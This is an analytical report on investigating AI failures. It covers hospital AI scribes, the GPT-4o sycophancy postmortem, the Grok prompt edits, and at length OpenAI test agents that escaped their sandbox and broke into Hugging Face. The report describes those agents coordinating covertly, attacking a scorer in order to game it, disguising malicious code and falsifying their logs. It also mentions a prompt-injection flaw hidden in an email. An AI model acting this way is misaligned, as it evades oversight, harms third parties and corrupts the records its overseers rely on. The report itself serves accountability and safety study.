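In the knee case, the hospital knows the patient, the staff and the consequences. The vendor may control the system logs and performance data, as health lawyer Alaap Shah explains in PYMNTS's *Hospitals Can't Outsource AI Accountability*. One clinic might see the error only once. The vendor could search notes from many clinics for the same error, but it has no reason to do so unless a clinic reports the problem.

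*Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* reports that independent safety checks are hard because the underlying models are proprietary and differ between products. The study relied on clinicians to audit their own notes.

Contracts can make vendors less interested in investigating errors. Ratwani says that vendors of electronic health records typically have a "hold-harmless clause", which leaves the hospital responsible for errors, and sees something similar happening with AI. According to ArentFox Schiff's *AI Service Agreements in Health Care*, AI vendors typically try to disclaim responsibility for what their systems produce in response to users' inputs. Medical Economics (2026) reports that in most states, the physician remains responsible for any AI recommendation used in patient care. Healthcare Dive found no public malpractice cases involving AI scribes, although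 some may be under way.

The hospital therefore has the stronger legal reason to fix the fault, though the vendor may be the only one able to fix it. But moving all the liability to the vendor would give the hospital less legal reason to make sure doctors have time to check their notes. Ratwani favors sharing responsibility among those who contribute to a safety issue. For example, a vendor could pay for a software fault and a hospital for failing to train its staff.

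Hospitals can negotiate contract terms before they buy an AI system. Shah recommends requiring vendors to log events, preserve records and allow audits. Michelle Mello, a health law scholar, told Stanford HAI, an AI institute, that hospitals have strong bargaining power because many vendors want their business, often in exchange for patient data. A small clinic may have less leverage than a large hospital system.

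Joyce and colleagues suggest that policymakers consider safe harbors or other liability protections to encourage hospitals to share information about AI failures. These protections might reassure a hospital's lawyers, but they would not give the hospital access to the vendor's logs. Much of what the vendor needs is factual, such as the recording, the draft and the software version. Where privacy rules allow, a hospital could send this information without including its staff's frank discussion of who should have noticed the error.

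A shared monitoring system could help find faults that affect more than one hospital. In November 2026, chief executive Marcus Schabacker said ECRI had an FDA contract to help develop a way to measure how AI devices perform in real use. According to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026), ECRI had begun receiving reports about AI and was looking for hospitals to join the project, but Schabacker gave no timetable.

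Schabacker also urged hospitals to decide who has the authority to take a faulty tool out of use. In the knee case, the clinic could return to typed notes before the vendor found the cause, as long as someone had that authority and staff still knew how to work without the scribe.

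## Published postmortems from AI companies

A hospital that reports a fault in an AI tool may never learn what the vendor found. Some AI developers do publish their findings after a failure, in a format that software companies devised for outages. In their 2025 and 2026 reports, the developers explained technical causes in detail but wrote much less about who had decided to release a faulty product and how it had affected users.

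### How software engineers review an outage

John Allspaw of the online marketplace Etsy described the blameless postmortem in a 2012 essay, now published on Kitchen Soap as *Learning from Failure at Etsy*. Engineers who contributed to an outage recount, without fear of punishment, what they did and when, what they saw, and what they expected and assumed. Like Reason, Allspaw argues that people who expect punishment leave out the details needed to prevent the next failure. If someone deleted the wrong database, for example, the reviewers need to find out why it looked like the right one.

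Etsy's *Blameless problem solving* and Google's *Postmortem Culture*, a chapter of its book on keeping large services running, describe similar steps:

1. The company decides in advance which events call for a postmortem. Google's usual triggers include a visible outage above some threshold, any loss of data, an emergency rollback and a failure of monitoring. Anyone with a stake in the event can also request one.
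2. The people involved build a shared timeline.
3. They look for contributing causes without accusing any person or team.
4. They agree on fixes. Etsy wants the engineers who made the error to help choose them, and gives those engineers the authority to improve safety.
5. At Google, senior engineers review the draft. They check that the team saved the key data, assessed the full impact, went deep enough into the cause and gave the fixes the right priority.
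6. The team sends the postmortem to everyone in the company who could learn from it and files it where others can find it.

Several of these steps, such as fixed triggers and written decisions, match reforms that doctors have proposed for M&M conferences. Google credits its postmortems with reducing outages but gives no figures, so the evidence that postmortems work is no stronger than the evidence that the conferences do.

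Allspaw argues that engineers are still accountable under blameless review because they must help prevent the next failure. Code for America's *From Accident to Investment* calls this "forward-looking accountability". Like Bosk's surgeons, though, the engineers answer to their colleagues and not to the people affected. Companies also usually keep their postmortems internal. A company that publishes one must expect customers, regulators and plaintiffs' lawyers to read it, and may leave out things it would tell its own engineers.

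### OpenAI's two accounts of the GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model it offered in ChatGPT. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

Within days, OpenAI published a short explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company said it had relied too much on short-term feedback, and promised better training and more testing. It did not mention that anyone had doubts before the release. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, called this account "relatively thin" but compared OpenAI's second account to a good outage postmortem.

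OpenAI published the second account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, on 2 May 2025. During training, OpenAI scores a model's responses with several "reward signals" and adjusts the model to favor those that score well. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, and OpenAI believed that this signal and other changes had together weakened the main signal that limited sycophancy.

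OpenAI had several chances to catch the sycophancy in GPT-4o. Staff had been discussing the risk for some time, and researchers were studying related issues, but no test before release measured it. Some expert testers said the model's behavior "felt" slightly off. However, its scores on standard tests were good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. OpenAI released it anyway, and later said this was "the wrong call".

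By Sunday 27 April, the company could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's instructions that night and on Monday began a rollback to the previous version that took about 24 hours. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy, to let concerns about behavior block a release even when the metrics looked good, and to announce small updates as well as large ones.

OpenAI did not disclose how many testers objected, who made the final decision, how many people received harmful advice or when the new procedures would be in place. It also offered nothing to users who had acted on that advice. Outsiders cannot easily check whether concerns about a model's behavior can now block a release unless OpenAI tells them when this happens.

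### Anthropic's reports of 2025 and 2026

In August and early September 2025, three bugs made Anthropic's Claude models give worse answers. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*, some requests went to the wrong servers, some answers contained odd characters or broken code, and the system chose lower-quality responses too often. In the worst hour, the routing bug affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025).

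Users began complaining in early August. Anthropic found the complaints hard to distinguish from the usual variation in feedback, and began investigating only in late August, when they had become more frequent and persistent. On 12 September it announced in a status notice, *Model output quality* (2025), that it had found the causes, and promised a technical postmortem for the following week.

In *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), Anthropic described three bugs that had degraded Claude's responses and explained its fixes. It promised more sensitive quality tests and denied that it ever reduces quality because of demand or server load. The company acknowledged that it does not usually share so much detail about its infrastructure, and the software developer Simon Willison was glad to see that detail. But a customer who had relied on a corrupted answer would have learned why the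 answer was corrupted and not what Anthropic would do about the consequences.

The most informative comparable report of 2026 is Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published in April. It traced complaints about Claude Code, the company's programming tool, to three changes. Users had reported very different symptoms depending on when and how they used the tool, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026).

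| Change | Effect | Why Anthropic released it | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 March: less reasoning by default, to shorten long waits | Users found the tool less intelligent | Its tests had shown only slightly lower intelligence, and it accepted the trade-off | 7 April |
| 26 March: deletion of old reasoning from sessions idle for over an hour | A bug deleted it on every later turn, so Claude became forgetful and repetitive | The bug passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test | 10 April |
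| 16 April: an instruction to keep answers short | Coding got worse, with a 3% drop on one evaluation | Weeks of testing with a narrower set of evaluations had shown no problem | 20 April |

Two unrelated experiments made the second fault hard to reproduce, and staff took more than a week to find its cause. Anthropic then had two of its models review the faulty code. The newer one found the bug when it had access to all the relevant code, but the older one did not. The company promised to test every change to the tool's instructions more broadly, release changes more gradually, and have more of its staff use the version that customers get. It also reset usage limits for all subscribers, which gave them some compensation, but it did not say how many people the faults had affected.

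Anthropic wrote in the same report that it never intentionally degrades its models, yet it had knowingly chosen a default setting that scored slightly lower in its own tests. These can both be true, because the model itself had not changed and users could switch the setting back, but the distinction might not matter to someone who had kept the default.

In both years, users noticed the decline in quality before Anthropic's tests detected it. The causes were different, so the second episode does not prove that the first fixes failed, but the company still depended on complaints to detect such declines. Outsiders can compare the two episodes only because Anthropic published both reports.

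### When xAI blamed an employee

Elon Musk's company xAI explained two failures of its chatbot Grok very differently. In February 2025, users found that Grok's instructions told it to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025) reported that xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin publicly blamed a former OpenAI employee. Babuschkin wrote that the employee had not "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet" and had not asked for confirmation. According to eWeek, he also said that code reviewers had missed the change and that "people make mistakes". A former xAI engineer quoted by VentureBeat asked whether people could really change Grok's instructions without review.

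On 14 May, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions, including one about a baseball player's salary. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* reports that someone deleted many of the replies and that xAI ignored reporters' questions for more than a day. The company then blamed an "unauthorized modification" of Grok's instructions, in a statement quoted by 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025). xAI said that someone had "circumvented" its review process and that it would add checks on employees, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025). The Decoder (2025) noted that Grok's instructions later appeared on the code-sharing site GitHub, so outsiders could check them.

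Blaming an individual left the more useful questions unanswered. In February, xAI learned that one employee's edit could reach the public without effective review. Its May statement did not explain why this was still possible three months later. In Reason's terms, the edit was the active failure and the weak control was the latent condition. The second edit might never have reached users if xAI had fixed that control after the first.

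Under Marx's classification, the two employees may deserve different treatment. By Babuschkin's account, the first had seen critical posts about Grok and thought the change would help. That sounds like at-risk behavior, which calls for coaching. Babuschkin did not name the person, but mentioning their former employer may have let colleagues guess who it was. If the second employee knowingly evaded a review to insert a political message, the act was deliberate and discipline would be fair. But xAI published no evidence of what that person knew or intended, and Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* notes that the company did not disclose what happened to the staff involved.

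A company should attribute a failure to someone's choice only after an inquiry has heard that person's side, and it should also explain why its controls didn't stop that choice from taking effect. The public seldom needs a junior employee's name, but it has a better claim to know which senior role approved a risky release. When OpenAI wrote "we decided to launch," it protected whoever overruled the testers as well as the engineers and the testers themselves.

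### The GPT-4o update as an M&M case

The table below applies the eight-slide template from the University of Michigan's surgeons to the GPT-4o update. The middle column is based on OpenAI's account, except for the research on slide 6 and the question on slide 8.

| Slide | The GPT-4o case | What only OpenAI could add |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Title | Release of a sycophantic update to ChatGPT | A presenter who took part in the decision |
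| 2. Case information | Safety event: the model validated doubts and urged impulsive actions | How many conversations this affected, and any known injuries |
| 3. Case review | Testers voice doubts; release on 24–25 April; new instructions on 27 April; rollback from 28 April | The date and wording of each tester's warning, and who read it |
| 4. Potential contributing factors | Staff trusted favorable numbers over testers' impressions and expected a "fairly subtle" update | Whether a deadline or a competitor's plans influenced the decision |
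| 5. Apparent cause analysis | A new reward signal based on user ratings, together with other changes, probably weakened the main signal; no test before release measured sycophancy | Results from retraining the model without each change in turn |
| 6. Literature review | Studies from 2023 and 2024 on feedback that rewards agreement | OpenAI's own unpublished research |
| 7. Summary and action items | Test for sycophancy; let behavior concerns block a release | An owner and deadline for each fix, and proof that it works |
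| 8. Moderator-led discussion | Who can stop a release when testers object but users seem happy? | Answers from the testers and from the person who overruled them |

The literature slide adds the most to OpenAI's account. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) cites earlier studies as evidence that users may reward answers for being agreeable instead of correct. The danger was therefore known outside the company before it added the thumbs-up signal. OpenAI's published guidelines for its models also discouraged sycophancy. A surgeon presenting a comparable case would have to explain why the team had departed from a known standard.

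An outsider can fill in much of the middle column but almost none of the right one. The fifth slide would be difficult even for OpenAI, which said only that the changes "may have played a part". Retraining the model several times would be expensive, but it could separate the effects of changes that people could only guess at in a discussion.

### How an AI failure differs from a clinician's error

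One faulty update can affect everyone who uses a product, whereas a surgeon's mistake usually harms one patient. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week in April 2025. If, hypothetically, one in 100,000 of them had made a bad decision because of the model's flattery, 5,000 people would have done so. Each case might look minor or have several possible causes, so reviewers who waited for one serious injury could miss the pattern. AI companies can also apply a fix faster. OpenAI restored the old model for everyone in about a day, but a hospital would need much longer to retrain all its surgeons.

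The cause may also lie in training done months earlier. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes the company's investigation into why its models kept mentioning goblins. After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%. The company eventually found that a reward meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality had favored responses that mentioned goblins or gremlins. That personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but two-thirds of its mentions of goblins.

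The habit then spread to responses where nobody had selected the personality, probably in part because OpenAI trained later models on text that earlier ones had written. OpenAI had already started training GPT-5.5 when it found the cause, so that model had the habit too, and staff had to suppress it with an instruction. Mentioning goblins is harmless, but a dangerous habit could spread the same way, and an investigator who looked only at the conversation that contained the harmful answer would not find its source.

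Another difference is that the company's own decisions may be under review. Blameless review protects engineers so that they will speak. When a company describes its own choices in blameless language, it applies to itself a protection meant for its staff. OpenAI decided, as a company, to release the GPT-4o update when warnings were available, and it does not need the same protection to discover what it decided.

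### The evidence an investigator needs

Reviewers of AI agents need records that a hospital would not have. Ezell and colleagues divide the causes of an agent's failure into system factors, such as training and standing instructions; contextual factors, such as the task, the tools and any malicious text the agent reads; and "cognitive errors" in how the agent observes, understands, decides or acts. They use "cognitive errors" to describe behavior, without assuming that the agent thinks like a person.

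In the Philadelphia case, the missing rule about forms was a system factor and the live police website was a contextual one. The cognitive error could have been failing to understand that the form was real, or knowing that and deciding to send it anyway. These errors would need different fixes, and investigators would need the records to determine which one occurred.

Ezell and colleagues recommend three types of evidence:

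- Activity logs should contain everything that went into and came out of the model and the software around it, including any written reasoning. That reasoning helps but does not always reflect how the model reached its answer.
- System records should identify the exact version and list recent changes to training data, instructions and code. For a severe incident, investigators may need access to the model itself so that they can rerun the event.
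- Tool records should show what the agent could reach, how it got access, what it tried to do and what errors came back.

One proposal would put the less sensitive information about an incident in the report and have the developer keep the rest for investigators. Its example is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let attackers extract confidential data by hiding instructions in an email. Microsoft fixed the flaw after researchers reported it, but the public notices left out the logs, so outsiders could not tell whether Copilot had mistaken the instructions for a user's request or had recognized them as malicious and obeyed anyway.

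Privacy limits how long developers keep this evidence. When Ezell and colleagues wrote, Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and some business customers could arrange for no storage. Anthropic discovered the false Philadelphia tip 72 days after the model sent it. If a 30-day limit had applied to that log, it would have been deleted by then. Ezell and colleagues suggest extending storage when an investigation begins, and keeping logs longer from the start where harm is more likely, such as when an agent can spend a user's money.

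They also doubt that developers should be the only ones to analyze their own failures, because outsiders cannot check the work and companies have little incentive to share unflattering findings.

### When lawyers stop investigators from writing

Companies that investigate cyberattacks often avoid creating a written report. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) is based on 69 interviews conducted between 2020 and 2022 with lawyers, forensic investigators, insurers, regulators and others. After an attack, the company's outside lawyer usually hires the technical investigators. Their communications may then fall under attorney-client privilege, and documents they prepare in anticipation of a lawsuit may have separate protection.

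None of the 23 lawyers interviewed always encouraged investigators to write a final report, and about half normally told them not to. After court rulings in cases involving Capital One and Rutter's, many no longer trusted legal privilege to protect such reports. One lawyer estimated getting a written report in about 75% of cases before the Capital One ruling, and going without one in at least 75% of cases afterwards. An investigator said lawyers asked for a formal report in fewer than 5% of cases, because it would have to "document all the screw ups".

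When lawyers did allow a report, they edited it. One asked for "no adjectives, no adverbs", and a former investigator recalled arguing for two or three days over whether to call a server vulnerable. Schwarcz and colleagues found that lawyers also often told investigators not to recommend improvements and restricted who in the company could see the findings. As a result, the engineers repairing the network might never be told what had failed. Google's rule that every postmortem needs a review would not help in such cases, because the engineers would have no postmortem to review.

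Lawyers were more willing to request a report when the attack had succeeded despite good security than when the company had performed badly. The written record therefore overrepresents well-run companies and is least likely to include the failures others could learn the most from. The same may be true of AI companies' published postmortems, although some serious cases do produce reports. For example, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) describes reports on the break-in at Hugging Face.

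The study is good evidence of how lawyers work but not of how common each practice is. The researchers chose participants known for this kind of work. They took notes because recording made participants uncomfortable, and later asked participants to check a summary for errors. They did not interview companies' own general counsels. Interviews alone also could not show whether the missing reports led to more attacks.

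Schwarcz and colleagues propose protecting the investigation, whether or not a lawyer runs it, and requiring companies to disclose specific forensic evidence and analysis in exchange. In the GPT-4o case, a similar rule could keep the testers' frank discussion confidential while requiring OpenAI to publish the test results, the timeline and the list of changes.

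## The Hugging Face break-in and its outside investigation

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. The review that followed is the fullest test so far of an AI developer's openness. OpenAI published a technical report and let outside researchers read its logs, question its staff and publish their own findings. By mid-November, California had sued OpenAI, and the company had fired three safety researchers, one of whom linked his dismissal to his contact with the outside researchers.

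### How the break-in came to light

OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could hack. It had switched off some safeguards and was running the models in an environment designed to keep them off the public internet. The models got out, used login details they found online and reached parts of Hugging Face's internal systems. Hugging Face found that the models had accessed five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

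The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) and the outside report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
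|---|---|
| About 26 May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert. Responders trace the activity to a hacking test, and on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | Responders looking into an outage find that agents have gained administrator-level control of an internal service. OpenAI takes it offline |
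| 7 July | Hacking tests resume |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face, which cuts them off on 13 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the break-in without knowing who was behind it, and says it has told law enforcement |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to suspicious activity on its own systems |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence linking its agents to the break-in and informs Hugging Face |
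| 21 July | OpenAI publicly discloses its models' role |
| 29 July | OpenAI agrees terms with METR and Redwood |
| 26 August | OpenAI and the outside investigators publish separate reports |

Hugging Face's early announcement helped both companies. OpenAI read it and got in touch on 17 July, as a customer worried about its own data. Three days later, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored and contacted the company again. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials and had seen the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. The companies might have taken much longer to connect the two events if Hugging Face had kept quiet until it knew who the attacker was.

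OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it made the connection and told the public the next day. Anthropic told the Philadelphia police about the false tip nine days after discovering it.

OpenAI's first public account was less complete than its later one. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had "discovered this anomalous activity internally". According to its technical report, the alert of 19 July concerned activity on OpenAI's own systems, and nothing then suggested a link to Hugging Face. Sources quoted by Reuters said OpenAI had no idea what had happened until after the attack was contained, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. The July post also left out the warnings of May, June and early July. Some gaps were unavoidable because the investigation had barely begun, but a reader could easily have concluded that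 OpenAI had caught the attack as it happened.

### The warnings OpenAI described

The technical report is most useful on the two months before the break-in. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) led with this period. One team saw the message board in May, and responders came across it again in June. OpenAI wrote that in early July, the leaders responsible for incident response still did not know that the board existed or understand why it mattered. They found a serious compromise on 5 July and added new restrictions, but the tests restarted two days later, and agents were back on the internet within about a day.

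What some staff knew had not reached the people in charge, as with the dropped blood-clot orders at Michigan. OpenAI describes staff failing to pass on or act on what they knew, rather than hiding it, so a stronger promise of protection would probably have made little difference. A rule requiring a full review of every near miss might have helped more. The 5 July compromise was a near miss for outsiders, and it came six days before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems.

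OpenAI has since expanded its automated monitoring of agents' actions and written reasoning. It aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes of a worrying sign, and expects them to pause the work if they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm was false. OpenAI estimates that this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, but METR and Redwood did not test that estimate. The rule about pausing is the more important change because an alert alone would not have been enough. Staff had received one on 27 June and let the test run.

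OpenAI had not finished other fixes when it published the report. It was still developing a tool to halt tests across the company and a severity scale to decide which behavior staff must escalate. It also promised to settle who has the authority to stop a test.

### What the outside investigators could see and publish

OpenAI's report runs to 37 pages and the outside one to 91, according to Fortune (2026). They cover different ground.

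| | OpenAI's report | METR and Redwood's report |
|---|---|---|
| Investigators | OpenAI staff, with outside lawyers and experts including the security firm CrowdStrike | Three researchers, who spent six days at OpenAI |
| Period | April to July 2026 | 26 June to 13 July, with nearly all the evidence from 7 July onward |
| Main subject | How the agents got out, what they reached, how OpenAI responded and what it will change | How the agents behaved, reasoned and worked together |
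| Evidence | OpenAI's own systems and records | About 1,300 agent transcripts, the main message board and conversations with nine researchers |
| Control over publication | OpenAI | The investigators wrote the text, but OpenAI could remove non-public information |

The investigators' access improved over three visits. OpenAI first invited them for two days and gave them about 285 transcripts, picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. The investigators pointed out gaps, and OpenAI asked them back twice. On the last visit it gave them 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a simpler search for agents that had used the message board. Wijk and colleagues substantially expanded and revised their report after each return visit. If they had stopped after two days, OpenAI's choice of transcripts would have shaped their findings, much as a senior resident who selects the cases shapes an M&M conference.

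They also could not negotiate away some limits during the visits. They could request data but not search OpenAI's systems themselves, and they could not run the research model behind about 95% of the agents involved, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. That was a sensible way to contain a dangerous model, but it ruled out a rerun of the event, a step Ezell and colleagues recommend for severe incidents.

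The agreement listed seven questions. Six resembled questions METR had proposed for such investigations, and OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the hacking test had contributed to the agents' behavior. The agreement excluded the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the damage, the company's own investigation and its planned fixes. METR had set out its proposals the day before the agreement. According to The Decoder, METR wanted companies to log these incidents systematically and, ideally, independent researchers to investigate the worst of them.

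OpenAI could strike out anything non-public except a general description of the terms. The investigators gave OpenAI a private report with more than 100 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning. Citing intellectual property, OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, so the investigators paraphrased some of the rest. OpenAI also removed some details about the main model's training and use. Wijk and colleagues marked redactions and stated that, apart from those they noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. This safeguard is useful because readers at least know roughly where something is missing.

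In a footnote, the investigators disclosed another weakness in their independence. They knew their report could discourage developers from inviting outsiders in again, and they acknowledged that this had influenced some of their drafting, editing and redaction decisions, though they stood by their findings. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000, for the analysis. England's health safety investigators can legally compel people to give information, so they don't depend on a hospital's goodwill in this way.

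### What the outsiders added

OpenAI's July posts named one of the models and described the other, but did not say how many agents had taken part. Wijk and colleagues counted about 1,200 agents on the main message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had intended to keep all the agents isolated from one another.

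The investigators also disagreed with OpenAI's first explanation, given in July, that the models had broken in to get the solutions to their test. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents had already worked out how to produce the required answers. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended, which the test's designers had not realized. The agents mistakenly believed that an automated scorer would check how they had reached each answer, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it.

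The two explanations call for different fixes. A developer worried about stolen solutions would store them somewhere safer. If the trouble started with impossible tasks, the developer would also need to find and remove those tasks, and train models to report when they cannot finish. An internal review might eventually have reached the same conclusion, but the outside investigators' explanation gave other developers a specific fault to look for in their own tests.

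The finding about motive relies on the agents' written reasoning, which has the limits that Ezell and colleagues noted. The three researchers also had far too much of that reasoning to read themselves, so they had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the analysis. Agents running on the same model had taken part in the attack. In one case, an agent had deceptively given a malicious change to Hugging Face's code a harmless-sounding description, and the model's review of the transcript did not make the deception clear. A second review by the model excused the agent's behavior. The researchers checked what they could and warned that they had probably missed other errors.

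The logs were not fully reliable, because agents had deliberately falsified part of the record of their actions in about 7% of the transcripts. Wijk and colleagues saw only small, obvious experiments with falsification but could not rule out subtler ones. Reviewers of AI agents therefore need a copy of the record that the agents cannot alter.

### What stayed unanswered

The most important gap is that neither OpenAI's report nor the outside investigators' report explained what the staff who allowed the tests to continue had known, or whether a deadline had influenced them. OpenAI reported that on-call staff let the test continue on 27 June and that testing resumed on 7 July. It acknowledged that, in hindsight, some of the early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but it confined its report to technical lessons and said it was still reviewing how it responds to such incidents.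 The outside investigators could not fill the gap because the agreement excluded OpenAI's safeguards and its handling of the incident.

Outsiders also did not examine what happened after 13 July, when agents went further into OpenAI's own infrastructure. OpenAI described that episode itself. The investigators did not study how the behavior arose in training or whether it was part of a wider pattern, although METR had wanted such investigations to cover both questions. OpenAI reported that the main model had been in training while agents had an unintended message board and internet access. This may explain the behavior, but nobody outside the company has tested that explanation.

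### The dismissal of three researchers

On 1 October, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organization. OpenAI said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports*, 2026). On 9 October, the company called this a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found violations of clear policies (Chan, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). It denied that the firings were about safety concerns or speaking out, but did not specify what the three had done.

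The researchers gave their side in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups and in posts on X. Korbak wrote that the company's stated reason for firing him was the way he communicated with METR. He said that talking to METR was his job and that he had received no further details. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models monitorable. The letter said he had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. Balesni believes OpenAI fired all three researchers for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests.

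Parts of both accounts could be true. An employee whose job is to talk to investigators can still give them something company policy forbids. An employer can also enforce a real policy selectively against people whose views it finds inconvenient. To judge the case, an outsider would need to know what the researchers shared, what the policy said about METR, and how OpenAI had treated other staff who did the same. Under Marx's classification, sharing too much under an unclear rule would call for coaching and a clearer rule, while knowingly passing on secrets the investigators did not need could justify discipline.

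Whatever the facts, the dispute shows that a company can invite investigators in without settling what employees may tell them. OpenAI already had the right to remove non-public information before METR published, which limits what the public learns. Punishing staff for a conversation can also limit what the investigators learn. A company that can redact the report has less reason to restrict what employees say in interviews, though it may have secrets it would not trust even to investigators.

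NASA's reporting system and England's "safe space" both let people speak to a body that keeps what they say from their employer. METR could not protect anyone from being fired. The three researchers feared that the messages about their dismissal had made colleagues less willing to disagree openly about safety. This is plausible, but nobody has measured it, and the same is true of the similar warning after RaDonda Vaught's conviction. The next outside investigators could reduce the danger by getting the company to state in writing, before any interviews, which subjects staff may discuss and who will decide whether someone has gone beyond them.

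### California's lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation in September, subpoenaed OpenAI on the 30th and sued on 16 November. In its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the state accuses OpenAI of misleading and endangering the public by developing dangerous models without adequate safeguards or monitoring. It calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and relies on state laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the suit singled the company out over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

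Companies often argue that candor invites litigation. The suit offers some support for this, because several of its allegations match what OpenAI and its invited investigators had published.

| Allegation | Where the information had appeared |
|---|---|
| About 700 agents attacked Hugging Face | METR and Redwood's report |
| OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks | OpenAI's technical report described several such signs |
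| Agents inside OpenAI could suppress alerts and disable monitoring | A disclosure by OpenAI in October |
| More capable models are harder to supervise | An OpenAI research report in November |
| OpenAI lost control of agents more than 80 times in testing, but publicly disclosed only 27 incidents | The larger number came from what OpenAI told state investigators |

OpenAI's admission about the early signals is one of the most useful lines in the technical report for both other developers and plaintiffs. California's partial apology law would probably not protect it.

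However, the suit does not show that OpenAI would have avoided being sued by staying silent. Hugging Face had announced the break-in and gone to law enforcement before it knew who was responsible. Bonta's office also had a subpoena, and could have sought the logs and timeline without any published report. The reports probably saved the state some work. They also help OpenAI's defense, since its spokesperson cited the "detailed technical and independent reports" as evidence of a transparent response.

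Another lawsuit, which Public Citizen and other nonprofits filed on 12 November, also suggests that staying silent about incidents does little to protect a company from being sued. The opening paragraph of Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites press reports of incidents involving OpenAI and Anthropic, including the false tip in Philadelphia. The nonprofits are also suing Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI companies, though none of them had an incident on that list.

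The last row of the table may matter most to a company deciding how much to publish. If California's figures are right, OpenAI had disclosed about a third of the incidents, and the state uses the difference as evidence that the company misled the public. OpenAI may have counted the two sets of incidents differently, and no court has yet ruled on the claim. According to Xinhua, the state wants $2,500 from each of two defendants for every proven violation. If a court treated each of 80 incidents as one violation by each defendant, the penalties would total $400,000. The state also wants any profits from the alleged violations, as well as court orders to change OpenAI's practices, which could cost the company far more.

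## When AI developers must report incidents, and when they did

US law largely let OpenAI decide how much to tell the public about the Hugging Face break-in. *Explainer-Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, September 2026) found no federal law that requires AI developers in general to disclose dangerous behavior by their models. Three states and the European Union have passed narrower reporting laws, but for most of the best-known incidents of 2026, those laws either don't apply or it is disputed whether they do.

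Older US laws cover a few cases. A publicly traded company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors. All 50 states require companies to notify people when a breach exposes certain kinds of personal information. But Fischer and Presta (2026) write in *AI Goes Off Script* that most reported attacks by AI agents did not expose personal data. They add that the main federal hacking statute requires proof of intentional access without authorization, which is hard to show when an AI system acted by itself.

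According to Hoefer, a White House task force told AI developers in October to report incidents with their models immediately and repair any damage quickly. It put Emil Michael, a senior defense official, in charge of designing a process for notifying the government. Courts cannot enforce an announcement like this, so the state and EU laws remain the firmest rules.

### What the reporting laws cover

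| Law | What the developer must report | Who receives the report | Deadline | Near misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
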